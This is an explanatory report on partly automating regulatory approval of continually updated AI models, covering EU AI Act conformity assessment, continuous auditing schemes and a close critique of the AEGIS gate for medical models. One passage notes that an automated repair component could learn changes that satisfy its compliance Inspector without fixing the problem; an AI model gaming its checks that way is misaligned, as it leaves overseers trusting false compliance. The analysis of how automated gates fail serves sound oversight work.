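# Could regulatory approval of continually updated AI models be partly automated?

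## What regulatory approval involves and which parts could be automated

Regulatory approval is permission from a regulator, or from a body acting for it, to sell or use a product. Medical devices, cars and aircraft need approval in most countries. Some AI systems need it too, because they are part of such a product or because a law such as the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to the risk of its use, covers them directly. Governments also review some frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available), but a voluntary review is not an approval.

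Regulatory approval usually covers one version of a product. A company submits evidence about that version, the regulator or its delegate compares the evidence with the legal requirements, and the company may then sell that version. But AI developers keep changing their products. They retrain models on newer data, fine-tune them (train an existing model a little further for a particular use) and replace old models with new releases. An update is any change to the model or the software around it after approval. Software might do part of the work of approving updates by checking each one, or the system's live behaviour, against criteria set in advance.

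Specialists call the work behind an approval "conformity assessment". *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, someone decides whether the evidence is good enough and issues a formal statement to that effect, and surveillance supports the statement afterwards. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a set of NIST slides, restates these steps as plain questions, the last of which is "What about assurances next week?" *Article 3* of the EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider (roughly, the developer)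 does this alone or brings in an outside assessor called a notified body.

### Why a one-off approval loses force

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wants to change a device must generally file again.

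*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes successive versions of Celsus Mammography, a commercial breast-screening product used in Moscow. Two of the paper's authors work for the product's developer. The product received its Russian market certificate in 2021. Separately, a city-run centre decides which AI products may connect to Moscow's medical image archive, and it tested the major versions on 100 mammograms, half of them with suspicious findings. To pass, a version needed an AUC (area under the curve) of at least 0.81, and no accuracy measure could fall more than 10% below the developer's claims. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Version 0.14 scored 0.73 and failed. The developer then enlarged the training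 data and changed the model's architecture, and version 0.15 scored exactly 0.81 and went into use.

In the later update from version 0.16 to 0.17, sensitivity, the share of abnormal mammograms that the model flags, rose from 0.84 to 0.92, while specificity, the share of normal ones that it doesn't flag, fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and the update met both criteria. On the test set, the new version caught four more abnormal images and wrongly flagged four more normal ones. But only about one in ten of the city's routine mammograms had suspicious findings, so the same shift there would bring roughly eight more catches and seventy more false alarms per thousand mammograms. A hospital's approval of version 0.16 doesn't show whether it would accept that trade. The test set was also so small that chance could explain the whole difference.

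Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns from new cases but loses abilities it had before. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, give this as one reason each retrained version needs careful validation. Updates also affect doctors, who learn over months when to trust a system. After an update, the same scan may produce a different answer for reasons the doctor cannot see. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that this undermines justified reliance on the system even when the update is legal.

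### Planned updates and changes nobody planned

The developer chooses a planned update and can test the new version before release. Regulators can sometimes deal with such changes in advance. In the EU, a change requires a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the matching exemption for changes that the provider specified at the start, and treats the assessment of systems that keep learning after sale as an open research problem. American device makers can obtain a similar exemption through a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes approved along with the device.

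Someone still has to classify updates to decide which ones need retesting. The Moscow centre retested a version when the developer had changed the model's architecture, but not after corrections to the code, when it relied on monitoring to reveal any problem. This is a sensible way to save work if the developer describes its changes correctly, since the centre learned of them from the developer's own notices and documentation.

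Other changes involve no decision by the developer. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can make a model less accurate. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the British medicines regulator, the MHRA. It distinguishes changes in the inputs (a new scanner, an older population), in how common the condition is, and in what counts as the right answer, as when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis. In one of its cases, a software update to mammography equipment altered the images given to an unchanged breast-screening model, and the rate at which women were called back for more tests tripled. An automated gate (software that applies preset criteria to a model update and returns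 a verdict such as approve, refer to a human or reject) would have had no new version of the model to examine.

Moving a model to a new setting can have the same effect as the passage of time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. The system performed well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but a trial run at 12 sites revealed a shift in the data that required a new threshold for flagging cases. It is less clear how often models deteriorate in use. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, but warns against treating that figure as a forecast for any particular kind of medical tool.

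Suppliers can also change a product unexpectedly. Many companies build products on a model that another firm runs, and the AI Act's term "downstream provider" covers them. If the supplier replaces the model, the product changes without any action by the company that holds the approval, which may not even know. Smaller dependencies such as file formats matter too. Ong and colleagues show an eye scan exported in different formats, with pixel differences too subtle to notice that still made a model trace the layers of the eye wrongly.

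### The five tasks of approval

Approval involves five tasks: setting criteria, collecting evidence, judging that evidence, issuing the decision, and suspending or withdrawing approval if the product later falls short. Automation would mean something different for each task, and different parties would run the software.

| Task | What automation would mean | Who would run the software |
|---|---|---|
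| Setting criteria | Software turns a written requirement into a runnable test, or proposes thresholds from past data | Regulator or standards body, often starting from a developer's proposal |
| Collecting evidence | Test suites run on every new version; live systems report their behaviour | Mostly the developer; an outside assessor if it has access |
| Judging evidence | Software compares results with the criteria and flags failures or doubtful cases | Outside assessor or regulator; the developer where the law allows self-assessment |
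| Issuing the decision | The verdict of an automated gate takes legal effect without an official's signature | Regulator, or a body acting for it |
| Suspending or withdrawing | Approval lapses, or the system shuts down, when results cross a preset limit | Regulator or assessor for the approval; developer or user for the shutdown |

Software can help to write criteria, but choosing among them is partly a matter of values. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) lists what a manufacturer should define before approval: the performance measures and their weights, the statistical tests, the size of change that counts as substantial, and what happens when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. The Moscow criteria had no rule for an update that raised sensitivity but lowered specificity, so version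 0.17 passed without anyone having to say which mattered more. Criteria can also omit something they need to cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element, and so cannot show that the pot is electrically safe.

Collecting evidence looks like the easiest task to automate. Software already collects telemetry, which is data about how a deployed system behaves, and the developer usually holds it. An FDA glossary similarly describes monitoring deployed AI as regularly collecting and analysing data on its use. But telemetry mostly records what a system did, not whether it was right. In Moscow, technical monitoring checked 593,261 mammograms for missing or incomplete output. The centre needed an expert radiologist to check whether the findings were correct, and that review covered 1,160 mammograms. The review scores dipped in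 months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to a change of reviewer. Version 0.17 also arrived in month 15, so the scores alone cannot be used to tell whether the reviewer was stricter or the model was worse.

A program can check whether a model's test result meets a threshold. Judging the evidence also means asking whether the test images represent the patients the model will be used on, whether the developer has seen the images before, and whether anyone left out difficult cases. A regulator that automates the threshold check but uses the developer's figures still relies on the developer to have chosen suitable images and tested the model properly.

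Unlike the judgement, the decision changes what a company may legally do. An assessor's software can report that an update meets every criterion while an official keeps the power to refuse it.

A false alarm does more harm when it leads to suspension or withdrawal, since a hospital may lose a tool it relies on. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, suspending the model temporarily when safety is at risk, and having a plan for returning to the previous version. It also recommends that a person investigate the cause before anyone retrains the model. Crossing a threshold is not enough to end legal approval. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer compliant must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate, taking proportionality into account, unless the provider corrects the problem. According to the European Commission's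 *Article 44* page, there is also an appeal procedure. Software could start this process and shut the system down in the meantime, but proportionality is hard to express as a threshold.

### Three meanings of automation

Companies already automate their own compliance paperwork. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines tools that report on whether an AI system complies with the Act after a user describes the system, fills in a questionnaire, uploads documents or chats with a bot. The report may save lawyers' time, but it does not grant regulatory approval.

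The FDA (2026) gives its staff AI tools, which it calls "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" by executive order. Such tools can reduce the time an official spends on an application, but the official still makes the decision.

If a rule makes an update lawful because it passed a test, an error in the testing software can put a harmful product on the market without any official having looked at it. The same risk exists under continuous certification, in which a certificate stays valid only while regularly collected evidence meets set criteria. Evidence that a chatbot fills in forms well, or that reviewers read faster with AI, has little bearing on whether such rules are safe.

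Existing legal language can blur the distinction between monitoring a system and approving its updates. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for monitoring autonomous robots, points out that Article 72 of the AI Act already refers to "continuous compliance". The article requires providers of high-risk systems to keep evaluating whether their systems comply, but a good monitoring result does not make an update lawful.

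### Which tasks, for which updates, at what risk of error

An automated rule can fail by passing a harmful update or by blocking a useful one. The second failure is easy to overlook because the old model stays in service and nothing visibly changes. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data, and they blame slow and expensive re-approval. Of 35 European notified bodies tracked in July 2023, only seven offered an audit within a year. Many of the FDA-approved devices were only a few years old and had not yet deteriorated badly, which may also partly explain the low update rate.

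Present law does not say how much error of either kind is acceptable. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) argues that the AI Act does not state how much confidence a finding of conformity carries, how long it holds, or what fraction of certified systems may turn out to be unacceptable. Certificates from notified bodies do expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, but a product that changes every month can go through many versions in that time.

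We therefore need evidence on which of the five tasks software can take over, for which kinds of update, and at what risk of error. In the Moscow case, this includes how often a version that is worse than the one it replaces would pass a test on 100 mammograms.

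## Proposed designs for continuous certification and tests of prototypes

Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment (CABCA) is a method for automatically checking an AI system against legal and technical requirements, both on a schedule and after each update. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, sets out the full method. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS contributed its AI expertise to the specification, as it explains in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. ETSI offers CABCA as one way to produce the evidence that the EU AI Act demands, but the Act does not require it.

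### From a requirement to a number

The provider starts by collecting every requirement that applies to one AI system, from laws and standards to company policies and customers' demands. Where these conflict, the law prevails. The provider then groups the requirements under broad qualities such as privacy or accuracy and lists the risks under each. For each risk, the provider writes a measurable requirement with a metric, a threshold, a method of measurement and a schedule. The provider records all of this in a single file that people can read and software can use as its settings.

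ETSI illustrates the process with an invented company whose AI assistant summarises customer support tickets. The assistant might copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs, so the requirement is that no personal data appear there in clear text. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The scan runs weekly and whenever the company deploys a new version. In the sample report, the scanner finds a rate of 0.3%, and the software records the system as conformant.

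The requirement "no personal data" became "at most 0.5%" when expressed as a number, because scanners raise false alarms and the company's own engineers judged that rate an acceptable risk. The metric also counts only the leaks the scanner detects, so a scanner that misses more leaks makes the product look safer. For example, if the scanner misses half the leaks and raises no false alarms, a measured 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, which is over the limit.

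ETSI requires providers to justify their thresholds and identify known sources of measurement error, but only recommends that they quantify the error. The example report gives no sample size, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.3% means 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs or 300 in 100,000.

### Evidence and triggers

Once the file exists, software collects evidence from logs, model weights, data samples, test results and incident reports. It compares the measurements with the thresholds and writes a report that links each result to the original requirement. The assessment repeats on a fixed schedule, when the provider deploys a new model, or after a problem such as drift, a fall in performance or a security anomaly.

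ETSI's other example is a model that forecasts demand for an online shop. Software checks it daily using the population stability index, which sorts a variable into bands and adds up how far the share of cases in each band has moved since training. When the index reaches 0.27 and has been above the threshold of 0.20 for three days in a row, the software marks the system "non-conformant (temporary)" and sets a deadline eight days away for retraining the model on recent data. The sample report includes no instruction to stop using the model in the meantime. It also calls for retraining without the human investigation of the cause that *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends.

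CABCA partly addresses the problem of suppliers who change a model without warning. A provider can write a check that queries the supplier's own assessment results, so if the supplier loses conformity, the assessment of every product built on its model will show it. This works only if the supplier runs such a scheme and gives its customers access to the results.

People review the measurement plan at the start, and again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or the requirements. ETSI gives no test for deciding which changes are significant, so someone must still classify updates, as the Moscow mammography centre did.

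### Self-assessment, outside assessment and the "living certificate"

CABCA offers three ways to turn a report into a formal status. Under self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the result. Under third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and its supporting evidence, possibly through an automatic data connection, and reaches its own conclusion. Under certification, an accredited body audits the results of either type of assessment and issues or revokes a certificate.

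ETSI suggests that certification could become highly automated, with the certification body's computers monitoring evidence as it arrives and renewing or revoking a "living certificate" without waiting for an audit. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* describes a more cautious version, in which outside auditors assess the data and a governing authority then decides about the certificate. Both versions automate the collection of evidence and most of the judging, but only ETSI's also automates the decision.

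The provider has a large role on all three routes. It leads the work of turning requirements into metrics, runs the measuring software and supplies the results. An outside assessor may verify the plan or accept it without verification. ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence and the certification body liable for applying the decision rules correctly. ETSI mentions integrity checks but does not specify how a certification body would detect a false figure.

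### Automatic repair, expiring evidence and private regulators

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes software that corrects violations as well as finding them. An "Inspector" examines the AI system and reports which legal provision it breaks and where. A "Mechanic" then changes the data, code, model or documentation and calls the Inspector again. The two repeat this until the Inspector finds the system compliant. The repaired system is meant to be ready to deploy without a person testing it, because waiting for a person would lose much of the speed Marino and Lane want.

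They recognise that wrongly passing a system is the most serious mistake, and they ask for an Inspector that rarely makes it. The loop makes this harder because each failed repair is another chance for a wrong pass. If the Inspector wrongly passes 5% of non-compliant versions and the Mechanic tries 20 repairs that all fail, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the errors are independent. The chance might be higher if the Mechanic learns from the Inspector's reports, because it could find changes that satisfy the Inspector without fixing the problem.

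Marino and Lane also want the Inspector's inputs to be complete, up to date and "attestable", meaning verifiable even when they come from an untrusted supplier. They call attestability an open problem. A company may also not want to show an independent Inspector enough of its system for a detailed diagnosis. Their paper sets out goals and a plan for measuring progress towards them, but they have not yet built the complete system.

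*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) focuses on how long evidence stays valid. Its method, Risk-Based Evaluability Design, labels each piece of evidence with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date, and a list of the components on which the result depends. When a component changes, only the evidence that depends on it lapses. For example, a customer service agent might be able to issue refunds, with a separate server that blocks any refund over a limit. Replacing the agent's language model would cancel the evidence about the model's accuracy, but it need not cancel the evidence that the server blocks large refunds, because that check works regardless of what the model writes.

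This could save a lot of retesting, but it relies on a complete list of dependencies. If the developer forgets one, old evidence stays valid when it should have lapsed. A developer could easily leave out the file format, for instance, which altered a model's output in the eye-scan example from Ong and colleagues.

Srivastava also explains why a test of the model alone may miss a dangerous update. He splits the expected loss from failures into three factors:

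E[loss] = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × E[severity, given harm]

Updating the model mainly affects the first factor, while updating the agent's permissions can change the other two. If a new version fails half as often but can issue refunds ten times as large, the expected loss could rise fivefold even as its test scores improve. Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented refund agent and states that nobody has validated it empirically.

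In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private companies to regulate AI developers. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. A certification body under CABCA applies an existing scheme, whereas a licensed private regulator would design its own, which might well include automated gates.

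Developers could choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking the regulators' results and withdrawing licences. The government would then need its own evidence of how often each regulator passes harmful products. If it instead used evidence that the regulators got from developers, it would be relying indirectly on the developers' data.

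### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

Marino and Lane cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. The legal researchers Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier propose "automatability triggers" to avoid imposing such costs. A legislature would pass a rule now that would take effect only once software could handle compliance cheaply enough. Legislators could agree on a demanding rule before companies could afford to comply with it, and companies would know what kind of compliance software to build.

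It can be difficult to decide when the condition has been met. Developers know most about their own compliance costs, and those who dislike a rule have a reason to overstate them. They also have little reason to build the software that would bring the rule into force, although other companies might build it to sell. Costs also vary between companies, and a tool that is cheap for a large company with orderly records may be expensive for a small one.

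Delaying a rule until compliance becomes cheap could also allow people to be harmed, because a product may become dangerous before then. A legislature could set a deadline after which the rule applies regardless of cost, but companies would then lose some of the protection that the trigger was supposed to give them.

The condition also has to cover accuracy, because software that approves everything is very cheap. A sensible trigger would require both a low cost and a low rate of wrongly approved products, and someone would have to measure that rate before the rule took effect.

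### AEGIS: four verdicts and an alarm

Few designs are developed enough for anyone to measure their error rates. AEGIS, an automated gate for medical AI built by researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, has at least run on real patient records. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues describe it in *AEGIS* (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026) as an internal tool that helps a manufacturer follow a change plan, and its "approve" verdict is not a regulator's approval.

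AEGIS works in cycles, which the researchers call iterations. In each one, a batch of new patient records arrives, the developer adds it to the training data and retrains the model, and AEGIS tests the new model on a fixed set of patients that never enters the training data. The main trial used a model that identifies patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AEGIS applied these rules in order and stopped at the first that fitted:

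1. Reject the new model if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66 or specificity is below 0.60, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the fixed reference.
3. Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored variables have drifted, or if its scores for fairness or explainability are too low.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

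The minimum sensitivity of 0.65 matches the average that systematic reviews report for the early warning scores hospitals already use. The fixed reference is 0.723, the sensitivity of the first approved model. Any later model with a sensitivity below 0.708, which is 0.015 under that reference, should go to clinical review. The researchers stress that all these values are illustrative.

AEGIS raises a separate alarm about the model already in use if that model's sensitivity on the incoming batch drops below 0.65, if it drops too far below the same model's score on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the monitored variables have drifted. AEGIS can therefore approve a new model and raise an alarm about the old one in the same iteration.

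### Eleven versions of a sepsis model

Afdideh and colleagues ran iterations 0 to 10 on records from a public dataset. The batches for iterations 1 to 5 came from ordinary patients at one hospital, and AEGIS approved every model. The researchers designed the later batches to produce particular verdicts.

| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of variables drifted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
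| 0 | 8,134 patients from Hospital A | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 5 | Ordinary batch from Hospital A | 0.753 | 0.929 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from Hospital A, half from Hospital B | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from Hospital A | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with severely distorted readings | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
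| 9 | 3,000 patients from Hospital A | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

Sensitivity varied much more than the AUC, which measures how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without and stayed between 0.912 and 0.924. The main change was in the cut-off for flagging a patient, which the software chose afresh at each retraining. In iteration 10, the model missed 57% of sepsis cases, but its AUC was still 0.912, so a gate that checked only the AUC against the researchers' floor of 0.70 would have passed it.

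Iteration 9 raises the same question as the mammography update in Moscow. Afdideh and colleagues describe it as a recovery that restored all metrics, but its specificity was the lowest of the run. If about 8.8% of the 4,067 test patients had sepsis, as in the initial training data, the iteration 9 model caught roughly 36 more cases than the first model and raised about 286 more false alarms. AEGIS approved it because the rules compare only sensitivity with the fixed reference and require only that specificity stay above 0.60.

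AEGIS rejected the model in iteration 10, but the corrupted records still entered the training data because the trial added every batch whatever the verdict. Corrupted records then made up just over half of that data, and the next model would have learned from them. The general design includes quality control and expert review before new data enter the training set, so a real deployment would depend on people doing that work well.

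### Why iteration 8 passed

Iteration 7 went to clinical review because its sensitivity of 0.702 was 0.021 below the fixed reference. AEGIS approved iteration 8 even though its sensitivity of 0.697 was 0.026 below the reference. Under the written rules, iteration 8 should also have gone to clinical review.

Afdideh and colleagues explain that the distorted batch was too small to damage the training data, so the new model passed all the checks. This may explain why the model did not get much worse, but not why a fall of 0.026 was acceptable when a fall of 0.021 was not.

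The likely reason is that AEGIS skips the comparison with the fixed reference when the alarm goes off. When the researchers compare AEGIS with simpler versions of itself, they note that a version without the alarm would have sent iteration 8 to clinical review, and they attribute the approval to the alarm channel "with gold-standard deferral". "Gold standard" is another name they use for the comparison with the fixed reference. Their tests of different thresholds support this reading, because no tolerance they tried, not even zero, sent iteration 8 to review. But they do not define or justify the deferral in the main text, and they describe the verdict and the alarm as independent of each other. The March preprint by Afdideh and colleagues contains the same written rule and the same verdict.

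Such an exception might be justified if the model in use is failing, because a hospital may need a replacement quickly. The researchers also suggest that an alarm strengthens the case for deploying the new model. In iteration 8, however, the alarm came from distorted readings, of the kind that a faulty data connection might produce. The new model's score on clean test data does not show that it would handle those readings any better.

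The drift rule has a similar oddity. It limits a model to conditional approval when 30–70% of the variables have drifted. Iteration 6 was therefore limited to conditional approval with drift in 41% of the variables, but iteration 8 got full approval even though all of them had drifted.

The difference between iterations 7 and 8 amounts to only about two of the roughly 360 sepsis cases in the test set. It matters more that the software applied a different rule from the written one, because a regulator who approves a change plan relies on the written rules. The regulator would need to test the software itself, with cases on both sides of every threshold.

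The small number of sepsis cases also makes the tolerance of 0.015 hard to apply. It amounts to about five patients and is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.024 for a sensitivity near 0.72 on 360 cases. Comparing two models on the same patients reduces the noise somewhat. Only patients with sepsis count towards sensitivity, and there are probably fewer than 500 of them. Afdideh and colleagues recommend a statistical test with confidence intervals for samples below about 500, but they consider simple thresholds adequate here because the full test set has 4,067 patients. When the researchers redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, iteration 7 got the same verdict in only 59% of the draws.

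### How well the drift detector worked

The engineered batches could show only that AEGIS follows its rules. To test whether it detects a real change, Afdideh and colleagues compared patients from two hospitals. For each of 34 variables, the detector runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two samples' distributions. The drift score is the share of variables that differ significantly after correcting for multiple tests. A score of 0.30 or more counts as drift.

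The researchers drew 100 batches from each hospital at each of six batch sizes and compared them with a reference sample from Hospital A.

| Patients per batch | AUC for telling the hospitals apart | Hospital B batches detected | False alarms on Hospital A batches | Average score, Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 0.083 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0.153 |
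| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0% | 0.266 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0.396 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0.538 |

With 100 patients per batch, the drift score separated the two hospitals perfectly, but the detector never raised an alarm because even Hospital B's scores were below the 0.30 threshold. Reliable detection required roughly 500 patients, and a small hospital might need months to collect data on that many. Afdideh and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for small batches or combining evidence from several batches.

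The average score in the last column rose from 0.039 to 0.538 as the batches grew, even though the difference between the hospitals was the same in every row. Larger samples make small differences statistically significant, so the score partly reflects the number of patients. The difference needed to reach the 0.30 threshold therefore depends on batch size, and a very large batch could trigger the detector over differences too small to matter.

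The absence of false alarms in 100 batches is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Even if the batches were independent, the true rate could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a hospital that checked for drift every week could expect one or two false alarms a year. The batches were not fully independent, because the same patients must have appeared repeatedly in 100 batches of 1,000 drawn from a hospital with 20,336 patients in the dataset.

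The average score for Hospital A batches was 0.002 or less, far below 0.30, so random sampling alone probably causes few false alarms. But hospitals also have flu seasons, new laboratory equipment and changes in admissions. Testing on random batches from one pool of records does not measure how often such changes would set off the detector while the model is still working well. The detector also cannot identify changes in how a patient's readings relate to the correct diagnosis, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

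### A reference that moves

Afdideh and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They evaluated it with the Dice score, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed reference was 0.726 and the non-inferiority margin (the largest loss of performance the test tolerates) was 0.05, so AEGIS rejected any model that scored below 0.676. It also rejected any model that scored below the last approved one. The researchers turned off clinical review and conditional approval because, they argued, a model that is only partly acceptable should not be used to plan surgery or radiotherapy.

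The score reached 0.742 in iteration 7. As more scans taken before surgery entered the training data, it fell to 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. AEGIS rejected all five models, although each scored above the floor of 0.676.

The researchers then asked what would happen if AEGIS allowed a small loss compared with the last approved model. It still rejected all five updates with a tolerance of 0.018, but approved all five with a tolerance of 0.019. The model at 0.723 barely passed and became the new standard, which made 0.714 acceptable, and so on down to 0.698. Although the rule allowed a loss of only 0.019 per update, the total loss over five updates was 0.044. The fixed floor would not have stopped the decline until 0.676.

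Scores varied so much between patients that the average for 200 test scans has a standard error of about 0.022, so such a small change in the tolerance should not decide the outcome. Comparing models on the same scans is more precise. Limiting errors over a long series of updates requires statistical methods that AEGIS does not include.

### When another model does the judging

Experts can supply correct answers in advance for sepsis predictions and tumour outlines, but not for much of what a chatbot writes. GOVLLM therefore uses language models to judge other language models. This makes frequent testing practical, but the judge's mistakes can affect the results. The judge may overlook errors that it would make itself, especially if it was trained on similar data to the model it is testing. A product's score can also change when the supplier updates the judge, even if the product stays the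 same.

ETSI's specification partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider to account for any AI in a testing tool when assessing measurement error. In practice, the assessor would have to use a fixed version of the AI judge and regularly compare its verdicts with those of human experts.

### What designers can learn from testing their own prototypes

A designer's own trial can show that a gate is feasible. AEGIS ran on two very different kinds of medical data, recorded the reasons for its decisions and rejected a badly damaged model without human help. Publishing the rules alongside the results also let readers find the discrepancy in iteration 8. Outsiders could not check for such discrepancies if a company kept its gate secret.

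Error rates are much harder to learn this way. Afdideh and colleagues designed most of the later sepsis batches to produce a particular verdict, and they kept the distorted batch in iteration 8 small so it would not damage the new model. They report that each part of AEGIS changed at least one verdict, but this was almost certain because they had built scenarios to trigger each part. They acknowledge that such tests verify the decision rules but do not measure how well AEGIS detects unplanned changes. They also made their claims more modest, from "successfully preventing silent degradation" in the March preprint to saying in the journal that AEGIS is designed to flag potential degradation.

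The trial also left out the people AEGIS would rely on. No doctor carried out the clinical review of iteration 7, so there is no evidence on how long such a review takes or whether doctors would make better decisions than the software. The researchers did not measure the burden of human oversight or the cost of computing and storage. The sepsis model used data from each patient's entire stay in intensive care, including the length of the stay, which a hospital would not know when it needed the prediction.

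A more informative trial would have separate groups build the gate and the updates. The group building the updates would prepare a mixture of better, worse and unchanged models without revealing which was which, and independent experts would decide beforehand which ones were harmful. Even a gate that stopped every harmful update would have to be tested on about 60 of them to show with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than one in twenty, whereas the sepsis trial included only one clearly unsafe model.

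## What the law lets regulators approve in advance or by machine

A regulator can approve a class of future updates in advance, or it can let software decide on each update as it arrives. With advance approval, an official still makes the decision, only earlier, and the EU's AI Act already allows this for high-risk AI systems. General administrative law restricts letting software decide without an official.

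### Planned changes under the AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. This applies even if the system stays with its current user, according to the wording reproduced in *Article 43 conformity assessment*.

Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of these changes and of the technical means for keeping the system compliant.

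This arrangement largely avoids the legal problems of automated decisions. The law has already exempted planned updates, so no authority has to decide on them when they arrive. The provider can use an automated gate to check that an update stays within the plan, but the gate's result is only evidence that the exemption applies. If the gate wrongly passes an update, the provider has made a substantial modification without the required assessment.

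For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it writes the plan, decides whether an update fits it, and holds the data that would show a mistake. Under the Act's stricter procedure for outside assessment, in Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment.

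### What the Act leaves undefined

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If its HR department also uses the software to assess staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, this is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The department could change who gets an interview by retraining the model on the last twelve months of applications, or by adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. The vendor could do the same by replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

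The Act does not explain when a change "affects" compliance. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) applies a stricter test to medical AI. It treats retraining as a substantial modification if the retraining alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation, so even an improvement could count.

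Khan and Saeed's reading and the Blue Guide's test could treat the same update to the Moscow mammography software differently. Suppose its developer had sold it in the EU with no plan for the update to version 0.17, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Khan and Saeed's reading would require a new assessment because both figures changed. Under the Blue Guide's test, someone would first have to judge whether the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found.

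It is also unclear how specific a plan must be. Khan and Saeed note that the Act sets no level of detail, and Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A plan to "retrain regularly on new patient data" would cover almost any update. An automated gate could check updates against a plan if it named the data sources, the tests and the lowest acceptable scores.

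The exemption in Article 43(4) fits a system that learns while in use more clearly than one in which the provider replaces a supplier's model. The provider could instead argue that it foresaw the replacement in its initial assessment, so the definition in Article 3(23) does not apply. But a provider may know that a new model is coming without knowing how that model will behave.

Even a well-planned update to one product can cause problems in another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. A planned update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system then receives scores unlike those in its validation tests, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. If each provider runs a gate only for its own product,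 no gate tests how the two systems work together.

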